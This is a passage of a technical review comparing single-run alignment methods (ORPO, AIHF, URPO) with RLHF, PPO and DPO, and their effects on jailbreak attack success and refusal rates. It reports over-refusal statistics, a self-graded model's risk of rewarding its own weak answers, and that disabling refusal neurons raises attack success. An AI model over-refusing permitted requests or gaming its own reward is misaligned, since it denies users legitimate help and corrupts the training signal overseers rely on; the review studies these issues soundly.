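The controlled comparisons on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models include DPO but not RLHF. Direct tests against RLHF are much rarer. The ORPO paper includes RLHF models trained for the study, but the largest has only 1.3 billion parameters. Two later methods, AIHF and URPO, also train in a single run, but they do so by merging the training stages and keeping a reward. Otherwise, the case that single-process methods match RLHF relies on using DPO as a stand-in, so it is only as strong as the evidence that DPO and RLHF perform alike.

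### ORPO against PPO on small models

Hong and colleagues trained OPT models of three sizes on HH-RLHF and, separately, on UltraFeedback. ORPO started from the base model, while PPO and DPO started from a model already trained once on the chosen answers with SFT. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same dataset, then scored the answers to test prompts.

The first three columns of numbers show how often ORPO won, in per cent. The last two are rough estimates of how often PPO and DPO would have beaten the SFT model.

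| Dataset | Model | ORPO over SFT | ORPO over DPO | ORPO over PPO | PPO over SFT (estimate) | DPO over SFT (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 | 73 | 88 |
| HH-RLHF | 350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 | 55 | 83 |
| HH-RLHF | 1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 65 | 59 |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 | 52 | 74 |
| UltraFeedback | 350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 | 41 | 80 |
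| UltraFeedback | 1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 | 54 | 62 |

ORPO beat PPO in all six comparisons, with win rates of 66–79% on HH-RLHF and 66–86% on UltraFeedback. At face value, these results clearly favor the single run.

Reinforcement learning seems to have made the 350M model slightly worse on UltraFeedback. ORPO's log-odds of winning are 1.42 against SFT and 1.80 against PPO. If win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, log-odds behave like differences in strength, so PPO is 0.38 below SFT, which corresponds to an estimated win rate of 41% against SFT. By the same method, PPO was barely better than the SFT model it started from at the other two sizes on UltraFeedback.

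RLHF normally improves on SFT, as it clearly did in the InstructGPT study. The RLHF baseline compared with ORPO hardly improved on SFT, so this comparison can't establish whether ORPO matches RLHF.

### Why the test may handicap PPO

PPO trained against a reward model with 350 million parameters, and a different reward model, almost four times as large, judged the outputs. ORPO and DPO trained directly on the preference pairs that were also used to train the judge. PPO received that information only through the small reward model, along with that model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning also pushes PPO toward answers that the small model scores too highly, which a larger judge is likely to score lower.

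Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the PPO models' scores are abnormally distributed and low on average. They attribute this to "instability and reward mismatch", noting that one reward model trained these models and another judged them. They still conclude that the judge consistently preferred ORPO to RLHF.

The design's weakness is the size of the model that supplied the reward, not the use of a separate judge. A fairer design would train two 1.3-billion-parameter reward models on separate halves of the preference pairs, then use one for PPO and the other as the judge.

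Reward mismatch may not explain all of PPO's poor results, because PPO is also sensitive to its settings. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO worked best with large batches, a rescaled training signal and a reference model that is slowly updated toward the model being trained. Without such adjustments, a standard PPO run may be a weak baseline even with a good reward model.

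### The trend against DPO

In the same experiment, however, ORPO won only 41.7% of comparisons with DPO on HH-RLHF at 125M parameters, about half at 350M and 70.9% at 1.3B. The trend on UltraFeedback is similar but weaker. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that ORPO's advantage grows with model size.

The win rates against SFT suggest that ORPO overtook DPO mainly because DPO got worse relative to SFT, which may be a matter of tuning. On HH-RLHF, ORPO's win rate against SFT fell from 84% to 78% with larger models, while DPO's estimated win rate fell from 88% to 59%. The trend didn't continue at still larger sizes. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, SFT followed by DPO scored about nine points above single-run ORPO.

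### AIHF: fitting the reward and the assistant together

ORPO simplifies training by dropping the reward model. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which keeps the reward model but trains it on both example answers and preference pairs. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns only from preference pairs, and example answers affect only the SFT stage.

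It has a two-level objective. The upper level looks for a reward $r_\phi$ that explains the example answers $\mathcal{D}$ and the preference pairs $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_{\phi}\; w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{P}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The lower level defines $\pi_\phi$ as the best possible assistant for that reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from an initial model $\pi_0$:

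$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big].$$

The second term of the upper level is the ordinary reward-model loss with its sign reversed. If $w_1 = 0$, the two levels separate, leaving RLHF's reward modelling followed by its reinforcement learning. If $w_1$ is positive, the upper level also judges a reward by how likely an assistant trained on it would be to write the example answers.

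In practice, the algorithm alternates between the levels. It first improves the assistant against the current reward, for instance with PPO. It then takes an example answer $y$ and an answer $y'$ that the assistant wrote itself, and changes the reward in the direction

$$w_1\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big],$$

plus the usual gradient from a preference pair. The example answer's score goes up and the assistant's own answer's score goes down, until the reward can no longer tell them apart. This gives the method a supply of rejected answers that nobody had to label, and they come from the current model.

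Li and colleagues argue that this uses unbalanced data better than RLHF does. Suppose two answers are equally good and people wrote each of them 50 times, but one happened to win six of ten comparisons. RLHF starts from an even split and then applies the reward from the ten comparisons, so it gives that answer a probability of 60%. AIHF pools the evidence and gives it $56/110$, or 51%. The example is correct but a little unfair, because a KL penalty ten times as large would also bring RLHF's probability down to 51%. AIHF's advantage is that it balances the two kinds of data automatically.

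### AIHF's results

In the small-scale experiments, Li and colleagues trained Pythia models (another open family) of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. These are the average scores for the 1B model with 10,000 example answers:

| Method | 5,000 preference pairs | 10,000 preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
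| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF scored higher with 5,000 pairs than RLHF did with 10,000, which supports the claim about scarce preference data. RLHF also clearly beat DPO on this test, so a method that only matched DPO would have scored well below RLHF.

Direct AIHF is the variant closest to ORPO. It drops the explicit reward and adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, so it has the same "SFT plus preference" form as the one-stage losses. It performed about as well as RLHF overall, better with fewer preference pairs and worse with more, but far worse than full AIHF. Merging the losses therefore helped much less than learning a reward from both demonstrations and preferences.

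The 7-billion-parameter experiment provides less evidence about RLHF. Li and colleagues lacked the hardware for PPO, so they used an online form of DPO, in which the model generates several answers, the current reward model selects the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The model they label "RLHF" is Zephyr-β, which was also trained with DPO. On six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, AIHF averaged 64.8%, their own DPO model 63.2% and Zephyr-β 61.7%. More than half of AIHF's lead over their own DPO model comes from TruthfulQA.

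In the same tests, Direct AIHF did slightly better as the SFT term gave less weight to the example answers, averaging 63.5% with $w_1 = 0.01$, 63.8% with 0.001 and 64.3% with 0.0001. At the lowest setting, and with a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO's initial push on a chosen answer would be about 500 times as strong as the SFT term's. The differences in score are small, but they agree with the finding on Llama 3.1 that a permanent SFT term limits a model's performance.

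AIHF, as Li and colleagues tested it on language, also isn't a single-process method, because every language model in their main experiments had already been through SFT. They nonetheless say that it integrates SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning into a single stage. AIHF started from a random controller only in a side experiment with simulated robots, where it still overtook RLHF, which started from a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. This is weak evidence that AIHF could do without SFT on text, because these robots have only a few joints to control, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

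### URPO: one model as player and referee

Unified Reward & Policy Optimization (*URPO*; Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the base model and removes the separate reward model by training one model both to answer requests and to grade answers. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no value model. For each prompt, the model writes a group of eight outputs, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

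Each training batch mixes three kinds of data:

| Data | What the model writes | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding problems | A solution | A program that checks it |
| Answers that people or models have ranked | A score for each answer | Agreement with the known ranking |
| Open-ended requests | Eight answers | The model's own scores for them |

For ranked answers, the reward is Kendall's $\tau$, which counts the pairs that the model's scores put in the right order:

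$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Four answers make six pairs, so a model that orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly scores $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Scores range from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

For an open-ended request such as the career question, the model writes eight lists of ideas, then receives all eight in a new prompt and scores each one. Those scores become the rewards, so the model could learn to write answers that it scores highly but that are no better. Training on known rankings is meant to keep its grading accurate, and Lu and colleagues delay the open-ended requests for the first 100 steps so that the model can learn to grade first. Their ablation supports using ranked answers. On RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, the model scored 57.2 before training,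 62.4 after training without ranked answers, and about 85 after training with them.

URPO meets the definition of a single-process method. The 100-step warm-up is part of the same run, and no SFT stage comes first. Lu and colleagues compared it with GRPO using separate reward models, one that outputs a single number and one that writes out its scores as URPO does. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates with GPT-4o as the judge:

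| Starting model | Before training | GRPO, numerical reward model | GRPO, written scores | URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 41.61 | 36.40 | 42.24 | 44.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT | 14.53 | 28.32 | 39.38 | 42.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 20.75 | – | 36.77 | 39.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training | 28.70 | – | 36.15 | 41.49 |

URPO's 2.6-point lead in the top row is about the size of the chance error for 805 prompts. But it also leads in the other three rows, by 2.5 to 5.3 points, so the advantage is probably real.

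The Qwen2.5 rows are a rare direct test of whether reinforcement learning needs an SFT stage first. All three methods did better without one. However, the SFT stage cut the win rate from 41.61 to 14.53, which Lu and colleagues suspect was due to an unbalanced data mixture. A better SFT stage might have reversed the result.

The untrained Qwen2.5 model is also an unusual base model because it scored within 1.5 points of Qwen's own finished assistant (43.11). Alignment training therefore had very little to add on this benchmark. The Qwen3 result is more persuasive because that model started at 20.75 and almost doubled its score in one run.

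With this method, training became unstable and performance collapsed on ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, so Lu and colleagues switched to a version that had received extensive additional training on reasoning data. They conclude that reinforcement learning works directly on a base model only if the model already has some competence. ORPO has the advantage here, since Gorbatovski and colleagues used it to train ordinary Llama 3.1 8B in one run and got a usable but mediocre assistant.

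The abstract of *URPO* reports 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 85.15 on RewardBench, but the two scores come from different models. The model that scored 85.15 was trained without open-ended requests and scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval, ten points below the untrained base model. Lu and colleagues did not compare URPO with DPO, ORPO or IFT, so how it compares with the other single-run methods is unknown.

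### How close DPO is to PPO

Two studies from 2024 tested whether DPO performs as well as PPO. Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to competitive programming. They also prove that every model PPO could reach as its optimum minimises the DPO loss, but that some models that minimise the DPO loss are not optima PPO could reach.

Their counter-example has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The only preference pair says that the first beats the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the new probabilities of the first two answers, the DPO loss is

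$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big),$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$, whatever the value of $a$. A model that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the unseen third answer 90% of the time is therefore a perfect solution for DPO. PPO could never produce it, because the KL penalty for writing an answer that the reference model never writes is infinite.

Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, and training may not reach every possible solution. But in a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23.

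ORPO doesn't share this weakness. Its SFT term, $-\log a$, reaches its minimum only when the model always writes the first answer, which protects the model from drifting towards text that nobody has compared. The same term seems to limit ORPO's scores after an SFT stage.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more detailed comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open assistant that had already been through SFT, with both DPO and PPO on five datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on exactly the pairs that DPO used.

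| Preference data | Overall: DPO | Overall: PPO | Instruction-following: DPO | Instruction-following: PPO | Safety: DPO | Safety: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 47.4 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
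| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's overall score varying by more than six points between the datasets in the table.

The gap between PPO and DPO varied widely across datasets and skills. PPO's 2.3-point average lead on safety came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where both methods lowered the safety score far below the 91.8 the model had after SFT. On the other four datasets, the difference never exceeded 0.7 points. PPO's most consistent advantage was in coding, where it led on all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points. Its 1.3-point average lead in reasoning came mostly from the Nectar data. DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness.

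PPO scored only 0.1 points higher than DPO on instruction-following, a category that averages AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval. But its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.4 points higher on average, and Ivison and colleagues say that PPO tended to do better on both versions of AlpacaEval. PPO's IFEval scores must therefore have been lower, by roughly three points or more. PPO's answers did better with AlpacaEval's judge model but met fewer of IFEval's conditions, which a program can check.

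Increasing the reward model's size from 13 to 70 billion parameters, with UltraFeedback as the training data, raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 73.6. The resulting assistant improved by five points on grade-school mathematics but by only 0.6 points overall. This is some evidence that reward models needn't be huge, but it does not show that 350 million parameters are enough.

PPO's lead may also have shrunk since. Gorbatovski and colleagues later got much better results from DPO with a $\beta$ far below the usual values, and the 2024 DPO models may not have been trained with a $\beta$ that low.

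### Training on the model's own answers

PPO trains online, on answers the current model has just written. DPO, ORPO, ASFT and IFT normally train offline, on a fixed set of answers that often came from other models.

An offline method can only correct mistakes that appear in its data. If a model has a habit of repeating one sentence forever, and no rejected answer in the dataset does so, neither DPO nor ORPO penalises the habit directly, whereas an online method penalises it the first time it happens.

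Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe how the French company Mistral AI uses online DPO for its open models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model writes two answers, and a reward model estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. The loss then counts both possible outcomes. Leaving out a rescaling of $\beta$, one can write it as

$$-p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad m = \beta\big[h_\theta(y_1)-h_\theta(y_2)\big].$$

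Ordinary DPO treats the winner as certain and keeps widening the margin $m$ between the two answers' implicit rewards. This method's loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the winner is better. If $p = 0.6$, the pair stops widening the margin at $m = 0.41$. If $p = 0.5$, the pair has no effect at the start of training, because $m$ is already 0. Any answer that falls into an endless loop automatically counts as the loser.

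The Mistral team reports that online training matched human preferences significantly better than both SFT and offline DPO. If that holds generally, a method that only matches offline DPO falls short of the best sequential recipes. But the team states this in a single sentence without figures, so readers can't tell how large the gap was or how well the team had tuned offline DPO.

They do report results for a related use of online DPO, as the last step in training reasoning models that had already been through SFT and GRPO. It substantially improved the chat scores of the 8B and 14B models. The 3B model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, although the company's own human evaluators preferred it. Online training may therefore matter less for very small models, which are also the least expensive for researchers to test.

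### What documented open recipes use

Few developers publish their full recipe. AMD did so for a family of 3-billion-parameter models, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instella*, describe down to the datasets and settings. Together with Mistral's, that gives four recent examples:

| Model | Training after the base model |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 Instruct | SFT, then online DPO |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | SFT, then GRPO, then online DPO |
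| Instella-3B-Instruct | SFT, then offline DPO |
| Instella-Math | SFT, then GRPO on mathematical problems |

All four recipes begin with SFT, and none uses PPO or a merged loss such as ORPO or IFT. Two families of small models can't represent the whole industry, but they illustrate how the methods that single-process alignment has to match have changed since 2024. In these recipes, reinforcement learning has shifted towards problems with checkable answers, and a reward model may now choose training pairs for DPO instead of supplying scores to PPO.

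The scale of SFT also affects how much a single-process method can save. Instella's SFT stage trained on 2.3 million example answers for three epochs, while the usual ORPO experiment uses about 61,000 preference pairs. A developer with millions of good example answers and far fewer comparisons has little reason to combine both in one loss, since most of the examples have no rejected answer.

### What a match with DPO implies

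If PPO is at least as good as DPO, a single-run method that does worse than DPO also does worse than RLHF. ORPO and ASFT do worse than DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, so we can infer without a direct comparison that they would probably do worse than PPO too.

A match with DPO is harder to extend to RLHF. IFT came within half a point of SFT followed by DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but PPO beat DPO on that benchmark by an average of 3.4 points in the tests on Tülu 2. Adding the two gaps would put IFT about four points behind RLHF, which few people would call a match. This is only a rough estimate, because the gaps come from different models and differences in win rate can't simply be added.

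The inference also depends on the skill being tested. PPO seems to have done worse than DPO on IFEval, so a single-process method that matches DPO there might well match or beat RLHF. The released ORPO models also had their clearest lead on IFEval. PPO led on every coding dataset, so a method that only matched DPO in coding would still trail PPO.

A direct comparison of single-process alignment and reinforcement learning from a reward model is now affordable. Both methods would start from the same 8-billion-parameter base model and use the same preference pairs. The reward model would be at least as large as the base model, and the online reinforcement learning run would be tuned as carefully as the single-process run. The judge should not have been trained on the preference pairs or on the reward model's outputs.

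## What the evidence says about harmlessness

Neither Hong and colleagues, who introduced ORPO, nor Hua and colleagues, who introduced IFT, appear to report an attack success rate (ASR) or an over-refusal rate, so their papers provide little evidence about harmlessness. ORPO's win rates on HH-RLHF don't isolate harmlessness, because that dataset mixes helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and a win can reflect either.

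Later researchers have run some safety tests on ORPO. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from studies that added or removed a stage in other training recipes.

### ORPO on safety benchmarks

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, came closest to a direct test. They trained three base models in one run each, using SFT, ORPO, or SFT on answers that reason about a request before accepting or refusing it. They then tested the models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, 420 direct and disguised ones from StrongREJECT, and the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

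| Base model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
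| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO did better than ordinary SFT in all nine comparisons, and only two of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. A single training run can teach a base model to refuse harmful requests, but each ORPO model also refused about a third of the harmless prompts.

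On Gemma, SFT with reasoning almost eliminated over-refusal, again in a single run. Whether it is better than ORPO depends on the weight $w$ given to harmful requests that the model fulfills. ORPO is better overall only if $w$ is above 0.80 when harmfulness is tested with StrongREJECT, or from 0.47 upwards with WildJailbreak.

Nguyen and colleagues trained ORPO on a different dataset because it needs preference pairs, although they say they held the training data fixed. The SFT models trained on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails. The ORPO models trained on 11,179 prompts, apparently all from BeaverTails, so they had nearly three times as much safety data. That difference alone could explain their lower ASR. All methods also shared one set of hyperparameters, although different losses often need different learning rates.

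The difference in data doesn't explain why ORPO refused fewer harmless prompts, since one would expect a model that saw no ordinary harmless requests in training to refuse more of them. The scoring may be partly responsible. The evaluation used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to detect harmful answers and a list of phrases to detect refusals. A vague answer, or a refusal in unusual words, therefore counts as neither harmful nor a refusal. An answer doesn't have to refuse outright to be labeled safe in BeaverTails, so the ORPO model could have learned to write such answers.

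Nguyen and colleagues also looked inside the models for the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after SFT and after ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after SFT with reasoning. This fits the idea that ORPO teaches refusal mainly through its SFT term, but doesn't prove it.

The experiment had no DPO or RLHF models, but *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compared ORPO with DPO, PPO and KTO. All four models started from the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B and were trained on the same mixture of general data and about 10,800 safety pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with human raters on 98.4% of safety judgements.

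PPO and DPO were the safest of the four methods. ORPO ranked last, and its safety dropped sharply on prompts from datasets it had not trained on. The overall safety score combines harmful answers, false refusals and a broader rating of harmlessness, so ORPO's rank doesn't show which kind of mistake lowered its score.

ORPO followed an SFT stage here, so this wasn't a test of a single run, though it may still be a fair guide to one. On AlpacaEval 2, Gorbatovski and colleagues got similar scores from the complete ORPO loss with and without an SFT stage, and DPO scored far higher than either. If safety follows the same pattern, single-run ORPO would also be less safe than SFT followed by DPO. That is compatible with the results from Nguyen and colleagues, since ORPO can do better than plain SFT and still do worse than SFT followed by DPO.

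### Removing the SFT stage

In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues applied either SFT or DPO directly to two base models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and to a Mistral-7B assistant. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added weights. The table shows percentages.

| Starting model | Training | HarmBench ASR | XSTest ASR, unsafe prompts | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
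| Llama 3 8B | None | 50.3 | 64.5 | 0.8 |
| | SFT | 17.0 | 50.5 | 18.8 |
| | DPO | 17.0 | 53.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 34.0 | 61.5 | 5.2 |
| | SFT | 0.6 | 30.5 | 28.4 |
| | DPO | 0.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 39.6 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| | SFT | 0.6 | 40.0 | 7.6 |
| | DPO | 16.4 | 26.5 | 4.8 |

DPO without an SFT stage does poorly on instruction-following, but here it reduced harmful answers on both base models about as much as SFT did, or more. It also led to over-refusal, at a rate of 2.8% on Llama and 34.8% on Qwen, although both models were trained with the same loss and the same kind of data.

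The experiment can't show which loss is better, because the SFT run used refusals from one dataset and the DPO run used preference pairs from another. Neither dataset is meant to teach general instruction-following, so these runs produced safer models but not complete assistants.

Measured harmlessness also depends on the test. The HarmBench percentages are consistent with a set of 159 prompts, which would mean the Mistral model complied with only one of them after SFT. The same model complied with 40% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The XSTest results were scored with a different protocol, which may explain some of the gap.

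Yu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why base models refuse at all. In Llama, Qwen and the Mistral base model, they found a small group of neurons, with under 1% of the parameters, that could produce refusals without the other neurons of the same kind. Switching off this group raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 33–48% to 88–91%. Safety training on these models therefore strengthens an ability to refuse that they already have.

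Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, tried every combination of the two stages on OPT-350M with HH-RLHF data. These are the numbers of acceptable answers out of 50:

| Training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 (42%) | 11 (22%) |
| SFT | 24 (48%) | 28 (56%) |
| DPO | 18 (36%) | 23 (46%) |
| SFT, then DPO | 22 (44%) | 33 (66%) |

Pant concludes that the combination of SFT and DPO is best on all metrics, but SFT alone has the highest harmlessness score. The combination leads DPO alone on harmlessness by only four answers, which is less than one standard error. Its ten-answer lead on helpfulness is about two standard errors, so it is more likely to be real. DPO was also at a disadvantage because it made one pass over the data, using LoRA, while SFT made two.

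The judge is a bigger problem. A reward model gave each answer one score for general quality, and Pant set the thresholds by hand, counting answers below −3 as harmful and those above −2 as helpful. An incoherent but harmless reply to a question about murder could easily score below −3. The harmlessness column may therefore partly measure how well a very small model writes in 50 tokens, the limit Pant set for each answer.

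Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, found a clearer difference between what SFT and DPO contribute. They left the model's weights alone and trained a short prefix, typically 50 artificial tokens, to make its answers safer. SFT alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, and DPO alone improved safety but damaged the text. Using both gave safe and fluent answers. A prefix has far less capacity than a whole model, so this result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

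### Adding DPO after SFT

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen2.5-7B assistant trained to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. SFT on 3,000 human-corrected examples made the model refuse 40.5% of 200 harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused all 500 harmful prompts.

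The second stage appeared to fix over-refusal, but the test couldn't show whether it also made the model modestly less safe, because every version refused 100% of the harmful prompts. The model did so even before any of this training, largely because its Hausa was so poor. The judge rated 96% of those early refusals as low quality.

DPO also returned the model almost exactly to where it began:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Quality of refusals |
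|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |

Lemofouet and colleagues interpret this as DPO teaching the model when to refuse but making it less fluent. The results are equally consistent with DPO having mostly undone the SFT stage.

The Arabic experiments by Zbib and colleagues are more informative because the refusal rate on harmful prompts could rise or fall. They used 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. The DPO stage had 20,000 pairs, half of which ranked a helpful answer to a harmless question above a refusal. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

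| Starting assistant | Before | After SFT | After SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 |

DPO improved Qwen2.5 7B's trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing. The model refused 89.5% of harmful prompts with 13.7% over-refusal, while linear interpolation between the starting point and the SFT result gives about 82% refusal at the same over-refusal rate. A different mix of SFT data might have done as well as DPO. For Qwen2.5 3B, the same calculation gives 85%, close to the actual 86.1%, so DPO did little more than reverse part of the SFT.

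ALLaM's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by four points, with almost no offsetting gain. Llama refused both harmful and harmless prompts more often, and its over-refusal rate rose by more than nine points.

DPO could also make models refuse many harmless prompts. With an alternative set of harmless pairs, two Llama runs that differed in the order of their SFT data refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless prompts. Zbib and colleagues ran each version once and did not control the order in which the software actually presented the examples, so they don't claim that order caused the difference.

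DPO did not stop Manacá-1B, the Brazilian Portuguese model, from complying with harmful requests. Menezes and colleagues tried it three times, using preference pairs from an existing collection, pairs that included the model's own harmful answers, and about 28,400 pairs from third parties. A second stage of SFT, which combined 1,539 refusals with helpful and general examples, was effective. It raised the refusal rate on 218 harmful test prompts from between 1% and 3% to 97.2%, with over-refusal at 9.2%.

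The contrast with *SafeEvo* suggests that DPO strengthens refusals more easily than it creates them. Llama 3 8B often refused harmful prompts before any training, and DPO cut its ASR by two thirds. Manacá-1B almost never refused, so DPO could make refusals many times more likely and they would still be rare. This is only a plausible reading, because the two experiments were very different and the Manacá runs were small.

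*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, builds DPO pairs in a way that fits this explanation. The model writes three answers to each harmful prompt, and the prompt yields a pair if these include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer. DPO then trains the model on prompts that it already sometimes refuses and sometimes answers unsafely.

### Preference training can remove refusals

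A second stage can also make a model less safe. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and continued pre-training each on a different kind of text. Every copy then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

DPO removed many of the refusals that SFT had taught. The table shows the drop in refusal of harmful prompts, in percentage points:

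| Last text before SFT | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Text about safety | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

The two copies had refused about equally often after SFT, so tests at that point did not predict the later difference. Safety text reduced the second copy's loss by about eight points on average, but that copy still lost 24 points.

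Reinforcement learning also reduced refusals. When Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach the models to find greatest common divisors, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the copy with web text and by 6.1 points in the one with safety text. Neither the arithmetic training nor UltraFeedback rewarded the models for refusing.

These were small models from an early point in pre-training, and the loss of safety may be smaller elsewhere. Ivison and colleagues found that training Tülu 2 13B with DPO reduced safety when they used Chatbot Arena data, but not when they used UltraFeedback. Lu and colleagues also found that a lower DPO learning rate reduced the damage. Their refusal detector matched phrases, but a safety classifier gave the same result on 97–99% of answers, so a change in wording is unlikely to explain the drop.

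### How much is due to the data

Adding a DPO stage also adds data, so most of these comparisons mix the effects of the two. Menezes and colleagues separated them by repeating their safety SFT six times and changing only the share of general examples in the mixture. As that share rose from 10% to 50%, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 11 of 34 to 2 of 34, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 16 of 16 to 14 of 16. At 60%, over-refusal rose again to 4 of 34, which could easily be chance. The samples are tiny, but the fall in over-refusal is large and occurred without any change in the number of stages.

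Zbib and colleagues found the same effect on a much larger test. Raising the share of harmless examples in ALLaM's SFT data from 70% to 95% lowered over-refusal from 28.1% to 17.7%, while refusal of harmful prompts fell only from 94.7% to 92.4%. This was a better trade-off than DPO achieved on the same model.

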